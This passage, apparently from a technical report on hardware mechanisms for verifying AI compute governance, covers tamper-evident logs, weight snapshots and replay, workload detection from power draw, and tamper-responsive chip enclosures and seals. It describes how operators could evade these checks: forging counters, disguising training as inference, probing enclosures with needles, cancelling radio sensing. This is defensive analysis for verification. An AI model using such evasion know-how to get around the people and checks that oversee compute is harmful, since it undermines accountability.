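Running the log in a trusted execution environment doesn't prevent a split view. A provider could start two copies of the genuine log software, both of which would pass attestation, then send the entries to one and show users the other.

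CORDE tells logs apart by their keys. When a log service first starts, it generates a key pair inside its protected environment, and the public key becomes the log's identity. Each copy of the agent service accepts one such key at startup and can't change it afterwards. Before sending any data, the user uses attestation to check that the agent service runs the expected software and to see which log key it uses. When the user later reads the log, the response must carry a signature that traces back to the same key. A second log would have a different key and fail this check.

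To prevent rollback, the user includes a nonce in each request for records. The log service signs the nonce together with the number of the user's latest entry. If that number is 19, the check fails unless the user receives valid entries 1 to 19.

Another copy of the agent service might have bypassed this by opening saved conversations while the user was offline and writing to a different log. To prevent that, the log service holds the keys to these conversations and releases the keys only to approved agent software that uses the same log.

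This gives each user a complete record of what happened to their own data. A treaty inspector would need more, because the operator could run a second agent service with its own log without disclosing it. The inspector would have to match the logs against a register of every chip and would still want outside witnesses.

CORDE's security depends on the CPU and GPU manufacturers, the login system and the program that runs the model, which must not leak data by itself. An automatic checker took under eight minutes to search the agent software for ways around the log, but it doesn't examine the program that runs the model, and someone also has to review the rest of the code. Anyone who extracted a CPU's attestation key, as researchers have done with earlier AMD chips, could set up a fake log service. Shiina and colleagues also exclude side channels and assume that the provider is a covert adversary.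 Such a provider could log an encrypted message that only it can read, but the strange entry would stay there for users to question.

The design is weakest in how it handles crashes. The log service keeps its signing key and latest state only in protected memory, shared among the three machines. If one fails, the other two keep running. If too many fail at once, the log's identity is lost and users can no longer retrieve their records. Users see an error but can't tell whether the provider had an accident or destroyed the evidence, so a provider with something serious to hide might cause an outage despite the suspicion it would raise. Shiina and colleagues suggest that each user could keep a mirror of their own records, which would preserve everything copied before the crash.

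## Choosing what to record and checking claims about workloads

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever goes into it, so designers still have to decide what a chip should record, based on the claim the record has to support. A developer might want to show that it kept a training run under 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, used certain chips only to answer users' requests, or trained a model only on approved data. The most informative evidence usually exposes the most trade secrets. O'Gara and colleagues raise this concern about monitoring in general.

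### Five sources of evidence

Petrie and Aarne list five things a guarantee processor could observe. One is the stream of kernels, the small programs that the host submits to the accelerator.

| Source | What it shows | How an operator could falsify it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory snapshots | The model and data on the chip at one moment | Swap the contents before a predictable snapshot, or fake the reads on their way to an outside device | Everything, including weights, unless only a hash leaves the chip |
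| Kernels | The type, order and size of the operations | Leave some out, or run modified firmware that does something else | The model's architecture and the training method |
| Network traffic | Which chips work together and how much they exchange | Add a cable that bypasses the monitor, or send dummy data | The cluster's layout, and partial results if the traffic is unencrypted |
| Performance counters | Operations performed, memory use and link use | Reset or forge them from the host | Scale and efficiency |
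| Power draw | How hard the chip is working, and often the kind of job | Tamper with the sensor, or reshape the job | Little at low sampling rates |

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that a host with enough privileges can suppress, reset or forge performance counters. The chip's own power readings have a similar weakness, and their accuracy is uncertain. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation states an accuracy of ±5% only for two old GPU generations. Readings from an external current sensor are harder to manipulate, because the operator has to tamper with the sensor physically or change the job itself.

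Petrie and Aarne recommend combining independent sources, because someone trying to cheat would then have to make them all agree. For example, if a chip logs no kernels but draws 700 watts, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

### Snapshot hashes and replay

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed recording the weights themselves. The chip's firmware would pause the job at random moments, copy the part of the model in that chip's memory to the host's storage and hash it. The chip would keep the hash, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspector trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

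The hash reveals almost nothing about the model, but it commits the developer to those weights. An inspector who later finds the hash can demand the matching weights and a transcript of the training that produced them. The transcript contains the settings, the data in the order it was used and a series of checkpoints, which are full copies of the model at different stages. The inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one in each pair and checks that the result is close to the later one.

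The inspector can examine a sample of chips. Suppose a rule limits training runs to *H* operations, and a developer owns *C* chips that each perform *a* operations a day. Continuing an illegal run for another *H* operations over *T* days takes at least *H*/(*aT*) chips. If each chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average, the chance that it takes at least one in that time is 1 − e^(−*fT*). A randomly chosen chip then holds incriminating evidence with probability

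*q* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*))

To catch the run with probability *p*, the inspector has to examine *s* chips every *T* days, where

*s* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

For instance, if *H* is about 10²⁵ operations, *T* is 30 days and *C* is 100,000 H100s, the illegal work occupies about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. With a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips hold at least one, so *q* is 3.6%. Examining 63 chips a month then gives a 90% chance of detection. Daily snapshots would reduce the number only to 60, while one every hundred days would raise it to 232. Snapshots can therefore be rare enough to have little effect on performance.

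Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. By Shavit's figures, enforcing a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 60 inspections a year among 100,000 chips, or about 6,000 among ten million. These figures apply to runs of at least 2*H*, because a snapshot from the first *H* operations doesn't prove a violation, as the developer could have stopped there. An inspector can catch smaller violations by using a lower *H* in the formula, but this requires more inspections.

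This arithmetic holds only if the inspector can recognise a false transcript, which Shavit leaves as an open problem. Earlier replay schemes, known as proof of learning, were meant to show who owned a model, and researchers later found ways to fool them. Shavit's task is harder because the developer knows the true history and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training itself. Random replay is also likely to miss a single false step. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and one contains an impossible jump, replaying ten at random finds it only 1% of the time.

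Shavit suggests requiring developers to generate the starting weights from a short random seed, so that they can't present the middle of a long run as the start of a short one. Developers could also log a hash of their settings and data before training, when they can't yet know which weights the chip will capture. Hashing the data in advance works poorly for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data during training. This problem has become more serious because leading developers now rely on reinforcement learning much more than they did in 2023.

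To protect trade secrets, the replay would run on a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, and the inspector would learn only whether the checks passed. Two rival states would first have to agree on chips for that cluster, which raises many of the same problems as trusting the original chips.

### When honest replays disagree

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. In a 16-bit format common in AI, adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in that order gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,504 after rounding, so the total is 0. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same short multiplication produces 0 on an NVIDIA L40S GPU and 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100. Such differences can grow over a training run, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

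Hawkeye removes this ambiguity for matrix multiplication by feeding carefully chosen numbers to the GPUs' matrix circuits and working out from the results how the circuits add and round. GPUs of the A100's generation add eight products to the running total, then eight more. GPUs of the H100's generation add all sixteen at once and keep 25 bits of precision instead of 24. A CPU program that follows these rules matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 blocks.

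The program is very slow. On a CPU, it took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, depending on the number format and the GPU it was imitating. An H100 can do the same work in about 0.14 milliseconds at the speed Shavit assumes, so the CPU would need about four days to reproduce one second of one GPU's work. Hawkeye also doesn't yet cover complete training jobs or attention, a central operation in language models. For now, an inspector could use it to settle a dispute over a few suspicious operations, if the inspector knows which GPU model performed them.

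A check that allows for small rounding errors takes less computation. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) uses a classic test for a claimed product *C* = *AB*, which compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx* for a random vector *x*. With eight random vectors and matrices 4,096 numbers wide, this takes about 170 times less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing all eight comparisons. Alpay and Başaran set the tolerance at three times the largest error they measured in correct products. Flipping a single bit in one result produced an error more than three times the tolerance.

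The vector must stay unpredictable until the chip has committed to its answer. Alpay and Başaran showed that a cheater who knew the vector in advance could corrupt the output by 50% and still pass, so they derive it from a hash of the claimed output. Errors below the tolerance still pass, and Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious provider could hide harmful changes among them. This risk hardly matters for a limit on the size of training runs, but it matters more if the developer claims that nobody has planted a hidden behaviour in the model.

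### How much data a kernel log produces

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs ten kernels a second and that describing each takes 1 kilobyte, so each chip would produce 10 kilobytes of records per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 1 gigabyte per second, or 86 terabytes a day.

Storing this is easy if each chip's records stay on its own machine, because each chip produces only 864 megabytes a day. Combining the records is harder, but checking a claim about a whole training run requires it, because the claim depends on how the chips' work fits together. A million chips would produce 10 gigabytes per second, which is too fast for one solid-state drive to write, so many machines would have to share the analysis.

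Ten kernels a second also looks far too low for some jobs. Asad and Grunseid tested an imitation language model that submitted roughly 69,000 a second with confidential mode off. If each kernel's record took 1 kilobyte, 100,000 chips running at that rate would produce almost 7 terabytes of logs per second. But the same sequence of kernels repeats at every step, so the chip could log the full sequence once and then a 32-byte hash for each repetition. At about 380 steps a second, each chip would log 12 kilobytes per second, close to the original estimate.

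### Counting operations across a cluster

Some rules need only the total number of operations that contributed to a model. Petrie and Aarne propose counting them in each accelerator's interlock, the component through which all its data must pass. The interlock keeps a list of every source that could have influenced the data on its chip, with a separate count for each source:

1. The operator switches the chip off and on to clear its memory. The interlock then chooses a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
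2. It raises this count as the accelerator works.
3. Whenever it sends data to another accelerator, it attaches its whole list.
4. When it receives a list, it adds any new sources. If a source is already on its own list, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. With separate counts, A receives a list showing 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A has already counted its own 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000.

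Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count. A million sources therefore take 28 megabytes, or about 30 with the data that marks each source's type. Petrie and Aarne consider this small next to the gigabytes that accelerators exchange. Sending the full list at 100 gigabytes per second would still take 0.3 milliseconds, a long delay for a short message, so a practical version would probably send only the counts that had changed.

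The total is only as accurate as each chip's count of its own operations, which might come from performance counters, kernels or power use. A developer could also bring in the results of an earlier run disguised as ordinary training data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor confirm that the data came from people, or requiring developers to wait months before using outside data. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and more than two years. Many developers now train on text generated by other models, so confirming that data came from people would often be impossible, and the wait would delay legitimate work.

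### Attesting to a job and its path

A developer may want to prove something narrower, such as having fine-tuned a particular model on an approved dataset. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to such claims. The job runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel CPU, together with an H100 GPU. Trusted software hashes the inputs, performs the operation, hashes the outputs, and combines these hashes with the GPU's attestation report in one signed statement. An outsider can check this statement against reference values without seeing the data or the model.

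A large dataset such as The Pile, a collection of training text that takes up more than 800 gigabytes, may not fit in protected memory. Training software instead reads records from the operator's disk in random order, and an ordinary hash would change with the order. PAL\*M hashes each record as the software reads it, then combines the hashes by a method that, like addition, gives the same result in any order. If the operator changes a record on the disk, the combined hash no longer matches the approved dataset's hash.

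PAL\*M added less than 11% to the time for common operations, which many developers would probably accept. It doesn't protect against physical attacks, and a statement about one job doesn't show what other chips were doing. PAL\*M would suit a regulator who asks how a company made its product, but it wouldn't be enough for a treaty inspector looking for a hidden training run.

As with firmware, hashing a program before it starts can't show whether an attacker took control of it later. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) uses control-flow attestation, which records the path a program takes as it runs and compares it with the paths its code allows. It makes one record per warp, a group of 32 GPU threads that normally execute the same instruction together, because recording every thread would produce far too much data.

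WarpGuard also checks which kernel the CPU launches at each point in the program, and with how many threads. This can expose an attack that uses only genuine software. In a robot, for example, an attacker might replace the obstacle detector with another approved model that rarely reports obstacles. Both the CPU and GPU would follow permitted paths, but the wrong kernel would be running.

The team, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, where it detected a known attack that takes over a GPU program by overflowing a memory buffer. The team describes the slowdown as moderate across standard benchmarks and eight AI inference jobs. WarpGuard works only if the operating system and drivers are trustworthy, and an accelerator's owner controls both, so it can help an honest operator find an intruder but can't restrain the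 operator.

### Telling training from other work

Shavit's scheme cannot reliably distinguish a chip training an AI model from one doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt from snapshots, and a developer could hide training on them.

Power draw may help check claims about workloads. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment that used an external current probe on one H200 GPU to record 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other programs. The researchers' classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Training was easiest to recognise when it updated the weights.

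The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference and recorded another 680 traces. For each disguise, they prepared the detector without examples of that disguise. It still caught at least 99% of the training for three of them, but it caught less for the fourth, which is the kind of disguise a real cheat would look for.

When cheating is rare, even a good classifier can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips are secretly training a model. If the classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the others, it raises 990 correct alarms and 2,970 false ones, so only a quarter of the alarms are correct. Repeating the test may not help much, because an honest job that looks like training will probably look like training every time.

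Two other datasets from 2026 include disguised training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses more than 1,400 records of hardware signals, and 59 of its 93 training workloads are disguised. It avoids detailed performance counters because they add too much overhead. A rival method that used 24 of them identified inference jobs with 87–93% accuracy but made those jobs run 13 to 54 times slower. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses H200 measurements in which short episodes of training are hidden within declared inference, which is closer to what someone cheating cautiously would do.

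Monfared and colleagues tried to detect hidden work without trusting the host or the GPU. They sent the GPU puzzles and timed its answers, because another job on the same chip would slow them down. Three kinds of puzzle kept different parts of the chip busy: searching for hashes with a certain property, performing a long calculation that can't be split up, and multiplying large matrices. The puzzles used considerable power and competed with legitimate work.

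Their fourth test, which is more practical, fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, requires a calculation on that data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. The two cases were easy to tell apart in 550 trials. When the researchers ran a language model with 72 billion parameters on the same GPU, part of the data no longer fitted, and the delay revealed this.

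The test slows other jobs very little, but it leaves them only about 20 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. It could therefore support a claim that a chip is idle or running only small models. It would be useless on a chip that legitimately serves a large model. An operator could keep the random data on an undeclared H100 instead, but would gain little because that chip would then be occupied. Monfared and colleagues have not measured how often the test would raise false alarms.

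### Choosing how to check

The simplest way to check a claim is to let experts read the logs, code and snapshots. Experts can make sense of an unfamiliar training method that an automatic check would fail on, but the work takes a lot of their time and exposes trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing the logs until something goes wrong, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or releasing them after a delay. That could work for a national regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality, but rival states would probably refuse it.

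Automatic classification can keep a developer's secrets on its own machines, but after a false alarm the developer may have to reveal the real job to prove it was allowed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead show that a different, harmless job triggers the same alarm. A cheating developer with a copy of the classifier could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, although a treaty may require both sides to know the rules. Inspectors can also save old records and test them again with better classifiers, which should help deter developers who fear being caught years later.

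Developers could also declare each operation, in advance or as it happens, while a guarantee processor repeats a random sample. Declaring everything in advance would let the processor reject a forbidden job before it started, but it doesn't suit mixture-of-experts models, in which the data determine which parts of the model run. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be able to repeat about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's work. At that rate, a developer who falsified 1,000 operations would have about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection, if the processor could see the chip's true memory. Repeating declared operations can't reveal undeclared ones, so the processor must also account for all of the chip's time.

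Developers could also be limited to an approved programming framework that offers only permitted operations or requires them to state a model's size before training. This would cause few false alarms, but researchers would have to rewrite their software and give up some unusual methods. A flaw in the framework could also let developers bypass the rules, especially in an existing framework such as PyTorch, which was not designed to restrain its users.

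For domestic rules, manual audits supported by signed statements like PAL\*M's look most practical, because much of the hardware is already on sale. For a treaty, declaring operations as they happen seems the best long-term choice, and Petrie and Aarne favour it too. They estimate that building a language to describe the operations and a system to check them would take about 20 person-years, and that tools to translate existing kernels would take another four. In the meantime, external current sensors could help inspectors decide which chips to examine first, so that a false alarm would lead to an extra inspection instead of an accusation.

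## Protecting the chip against physical tampering

Licences, location checks and logs all rely on keys and circuits inside the machine. An owner who can open the hardware unnoticed can copy the keys or disable the checks. An enclosure should stop this or at least leave evidence of it. Its designer has to decide what to enclose, how to sense a breach and how the device should respond.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for protecting model weights, calls for tamper protection wherever confidential data is in plaintext. On an accelerator, that includes the compute cores as well as the root of trust. The standard doesn't specify a mechanism for designers to build, because the choice depends on each facility's threat model and risk assessment.

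### Where to draw the boundary

| Boundary | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chip package | Changing anything inside takes specialised laboratory tools | Everything that leaves the package needs encryption |
| Circuit board | Can also cover a guarantee processor | Has to fit one accelerator's shape and cooling |
| Tray | Can include the host CPU and its memory | One failed part can affect several accelerators |
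| Rack | Fits standard dimensions and covers the NVLink cables | One breach exposes up to 72 GPUs |
| Building | Guards and cameras are often there already | The operator's own staff are inside |

Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. But a larger surface has more room for flaws.

A smaller enclosure leaves more of the machine exposed. If it covers only the GPU, an attacker could attach a memory interposer to the host CPU's memory modules and observe or alter the traffic. Attacking the chip itself would probably require a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material on a microscopic scale. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this equipment is getting cheaper. Two boundaries are therefore better than one, because an outer enclosure makes it harder to bring such tools near the chip.

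Attackers can also take a machine apart and rebuild it without its safeguards. Reports in November 2023 described assembly lines that converted gaming graphics cards for data-centre use. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components so that each part checks the identity of the others and won't run if one has changed.

### Meshes in the walls

The traditional sensor is a conductive mesh, a long, thin wire that runs back and forth through the enclosure's walls. A circuit constantly measures the wire's resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts the wire, or a tool that connects two parts of it, changes the reading.

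A mesh can react within milliseconds, and security modules have used tamper-sensing enclosures for decades. The mesh's main weakness is coverage, because a thin enough tool may fit between the wires, and every cable or pipe needs an opening. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which attackers used needles to defeat the sensors in card-payment terminals. In another case, researchers got past a chip's tamper detection by probing the chip from the back.

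A mesh also needs power at all times, including during shipping, so the enclosure has to contain a battery. O'Gara and colleagues propose triggering the tamper response when the battery is nearly empty, because an attacker could otherwise wait for it to run out. But an honest owner's accelerator would also erase or disable itself if it spent too long in a warehouse.

### Radio inside the case

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) proposed monitoring the interior of the case with radio waves. One antenna transmits and another receives, and the waves reflect off everything in between, so even a thin object changes the signal. The system records a reference signal *H*₀ in a trusted place. It then keeps taking new measurements *H*, and raises an alarm when

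distance(*H*₀, *H*) > *T*

where *T* is a threshold that the designer chooses. The antennas fit into existing machines, and after an authorised repair the owner can record a new reference.

Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested this on a working desktop computer. A robot pushed a needle 0.3 millimetres thick through each of 250 holes in the lid, 20 millimetres deep. With 7 gigahertz of radio bandwidth, the system detected the needle every time. Using that much bandwidth can interfere with regulated frequencies, so the team also tried 20 megahertz. With that bandwidth, the system missed 77% of the insertions at one frequency.

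A running fan caused further problems because its moving blades also change the reflections. To reduce the fan's effect, the team used a panel of 64 small reflectors and tuned their settings.

| Test with 20 megahertz of bandwidth | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off, random reflector settings | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
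| Fan on, tuned reflectors, threshold set with the fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, tuned reflectors, threshold set with the fan on | 0% | 23% |

Tuning clearly helped, but the zero false-alarm rates are less impressive than they look because the team set each threshold at the largest deviation it had measured without a needle, so those measurements could not produce a false alarm. The 2.4% rate is also per measurement, so an enclosure that checked itself once a second would raise a false alarm every 42 seconds on average if the errors were independent. To keep false alarms to one a year across a thousand enclosures, the rate would have to be about 3 in 100 billion checks. Requiring several suspicious readings in a row would reduce random errors, but it would help less with gradual changes from heat, humidity or ageing, which the team left for later work.

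The reflectors also make the sensor harder to fool. An attacker with an exact copy of the machine could work out how a needle changes the signal, then transmit a second signal that cancels the change. Secret reflector settings make the right cancelling signal hard to predict. In a simulation of this attack based on measurements, fewer than 10% of the needle insertions escaped detection at the best frequencies.

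These results show that radio sensing can work, but the conditions were favourable. The holes were already in the lid, a laboratory instrument outside the case took the measurements, and the needle was metal. A plastic or glass tool might disturb the signal much less.

### Keys made from the enclosure

An enclosure can also protect a chip while the power is off. Manufacturing leaves small differences between the meshes in enclosure walls, and a circuit can measure these differences to derive a secret key. This is called a physically unclonable function (PUF). The chip stores its sensitive data encrypted under the key and derives the key again each time it starts. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer derive the key or read the data. The circuit has to correct small errors from temperature and ageing, but correcting too many would also cancel out the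 changes caused by drilling.

Deriving the key this way removes the need for a battery, but it can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the same circuit switch to active monitoring once it has the key and erase the key if it detects tampering. The key also passes through wires and registers that an attacker might probe, so the layout should make them impossible to reach without damaging the mesh.

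Using such a key to disable a stolen accelerator is harder than using it to protect data, because the encrypted data has to be something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware. But the same firmware runs on every chip of that type, and Petrie and Aarne point out that one dishonest employee could leak it. Calibration values that differ from chip to chip look like a better choice, provided the attacker can't measure them again.

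### Choosing a response

| Response | What it achieves | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the keys | Protects secrets and prevents false reports | An interrupted job and a chip that needs new keys |
| Stop sending "all OK" | Tells others not to trust the chip | An investigation |
| Disable the chip permanently | Stops the owner from using it without its safeguards | The accelerator, or everything in the enclosure |

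Erasing keys protects a tenant's data well, as long as the erasure finishes before the attacker reaches the keys. It restrains the owner less, because the compute cores stay intact. O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing a key that the GPU needs to boot, but an owner who found another way to start the chip could use it freely.

Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator also send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that someone investigates if it stops. The chip should sign each signal with a key that tampering erases, or an attacker could keep sending valid signals after tampering with the chip. A broken cable would also stop the signal, but resolving such a false alarm takes little effort. The signal is useful in a data centre that inspectors can visit, but it doesn't help with a smuggled chip.

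A tamper response can restrain an overt adversary only if it disables the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this. Capacitors, which might be possible to add to existing accelerators, could send a damaging voltage through critical circuits. A new chip could contain thousands or millions of antifuses that permanently change its circuits. The most experimental method uses nanothermite, a reactive material on the chip's surface that a small electrical pulse ignites.

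The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Suppose each of 100,000 separately enclosed GPUs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each year. If every alarm destroys a $30,000 GPU, the owner loses an average of 100 GPUs, or $3 million, a year. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate a 1–2% increase in costs in typical cases, or 5% to satisfy regulations. If false alarms destroyed 0.25–0.5% of the chips each year, the losses over four years would use up the entire 1–2% and leave nothing for the enclosure itself, so the target should be well below that rate.

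The same alarms would hardly matter if they only erased keys and the owner could restore those keys quickly. A training run on 16,000 GPUs would have one alarm about every 23 days, while, according to Petrie and Aarne, Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. The alarms would be a much bigger problem if each chip had to go back to the manufacturer to have its keys restored.

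Adding sensors makes an enclosure harder to defeat but gives it more ways to fail. If any one of ten sensors can trigger the chip's destruction, their false-alarm rates roughly add up. A sensible compromise is to erase the keys when one sensor trips and disable the chip only when several do. However, an attacker willing to lose the keys can then tamper slightly more before the chip is disabled.

Petrie and colleagues want to separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This protects against a hacker who wants to destroy a fleet of accelerators, but not against someone who can change conditions in the building. If the sensors treat extreme heat as an attack, a cooling failure could disable every accelerator in the room.

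### Getting the heat out

A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out while keeping probes from getting in. A mesh between the chip and its cooler would have to sit in a very thin layer that conducts heat well. Ordinary plastic film would not work. If the chip has about 16 square centimetres of silicon, moving 1,200 watts through a film 0.1 millimetres thick would take a temperature difference of roughly 375°C. A material that conducts heat 25 times better would reduce this to 15°C, which is still a significant burden on the cooling system.

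The alternative is to put the cooler inside the boundary as well. An air-cooled enclosure then needs large openings, because removing 1,200 watts with air that warms by 15°C takes a flow of about 66 litres per second. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio to check the foam's shape. The fans would still disturb the radio signal, as they did in the desktop test.

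Liquid cooling is more promising. Water that warms by 10°C can remove the same heat at less than two litres per minute, so narrow pipes are enough. A sealed loop would be safer still. Its liquid would stay inside the enclosure and pass heat to a second loop through a heat exchanger in the wall, so there would be no pipe through which to insert a probe. But the pump and seals inside would have to last as long as the accelerators, since nobody could repair them.

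### Living without repairs

Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 run to hardware. That is at most about 360 faults, or one per GPU every six and a half years. At this rate, an enclosure around one GPU might never need opening during the chip's useful life, but an enclosure around a rack of 72 would have about 11 faults a year. Some of these faults probably needed only a restart, and others may have been outside the GPUs.

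Spare chips can cover the permanent failures. If 3% of GPUs fail permanently each year, a sealed rack must start with about 82 to have 72 working after four years. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be simpler in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of TPUs, where one dead chip disrupts the routes around it. The switches would need spares too. Power supplies could stay outside the boundary, where technicians can replace them.

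Another option is to allow repairs under supervision. An inspector could watch the technician open the enclosure, check the new part and reseal the enclosure. Radio sensing suits this better than a mesh that the technician has to break to get inside. However, each repair would give a dishonest operator another chance to hide tampering, so repairs would have to be rare.

### What a FIPS certificate shows

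FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that store and use keys. Accredited laboratories test each module, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the results. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), more than 1,000 validated modules are active. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* describes the standard's four levels.

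| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic; software alone can qualify |
| 2 | Tampering leaves visible evidence |
| 3 | Strong protection, including erasing secrets when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of entry from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

The best-known Level 4 devices are IBM's cryptographic cards. According to IBM's manual for the 4769 card (2021), Level 4 devices detect and respond to physical access and to attacks through voltage or temperature. Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices in April 2025, made by IBM and Private Machines.

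Level 4 devices with a current certificate are harder to find in December 2026. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) rates the newer IBM 4770 at Level 4, but under the older FIPS 140-2 standard and with an end date of 21 September 2026. All remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to become historical that day, and NIST's *Certificate #4079* shows that one for the IBM 4769 already had. New security modules from Crypto4A (2026) have reached Level 3 under FIPS 140-3, and ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* reports the same for modules from Thales. A buyer who needs Level 4 should therefore ask for a current certificate number, although an expired certificate doesn't mean that anyone has broken the device.

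Even a current certificate wouldn't show that a device can resist an attack by a state. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) explains that validation covers one module with an exact firmware version and configuration. IBM's certificate for the 4770 applies only when the card is in FIPS mode. A sales engineer told 808bits that over 90% of one vendor's customers turn FIPS mode off, although this is one person's account.

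A certificate also doesn't show how much an attack would cost. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the Level 4 devices they counted, but someone broke an older IBM coprocessor. The makers publish little about their tamper protection, so the lack of public attacks is weak evidence that the devices are secure. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost of breaking each additional device, which matters most for a licence scheme.

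### Enclosures for accelerators so far

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions a prototype that would cost less than $5,000 per unit. Its builders used standard components and did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne's 2025 plan still treats a tested enclosure as future work. The plan starts with a tamper-evident version. They estimate that adapting it from existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and that it could be ready for use within one to three years.

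No one has published a test of a complete tamper-responsive enclosure around a working data-centre accelerator. Claims that such an enclosure could run for years without costly false alarms, or disable the chip before an attacker got in, rest on experience with much smaller devices. The same is true of sealed cooling loops and nanothermite as protection for AI chips. Tamper-evident seals are a more realistic short-term choice, but only where inspectors can visit.

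### Inspecting the seals

In the earlier example, 300 random inspections had a 95% chance of exposing an operator who had altered 1% of a fleet. That figure assumes that inspectors always recognise an opened chip. If a share *q* of the fleet is open and an inspection detects an opened chip with probability *r*, the chance that *n* inspections find at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *qr*)ⁿ

| Opened chips that an inspection detects | Chance of finding one with 300 inspections | Inspections needed for 95% |
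|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | About 300 |
| 50% | 78% | About 600 |
| 10% | 26% | About 3,000 |

A larger sample can make up for careless inspection, but it doesn't help if the operator has learned to open and reseal the enclosure without leaving a trace, because *r* is then zero for every chip. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doubt that anyone could do this to a large fraction of a data centre unnoticed. Testers should therefore try to defeat a seal before a treaty relies on it, and using two different kinds of seal would reduce the risk that one method defeats them all.

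If inspectors wrongly suspect 1% of intact chips, they will make about three false findings in a sample of 300, along with the three real ones. A suspicious seal should therefore lead to a closer laboratory examination before anyone accuses the operator.

Sealing whole racks hardly changes the number of seals inspectors need to sample. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs fills about 1,390 racks. If 1% of those racks have been opened, inspectors would need to check about 270 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 14. But with so few seals, they could check every rack over a year or two.

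The operator must not be able to prepare for the sample, so inspectors should first get a complete list of chips and their locations, then choose chips at random and go straight to the machines that hold them. They should count any chip the operator can't produce as opened.

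## Proving parts of the design correct

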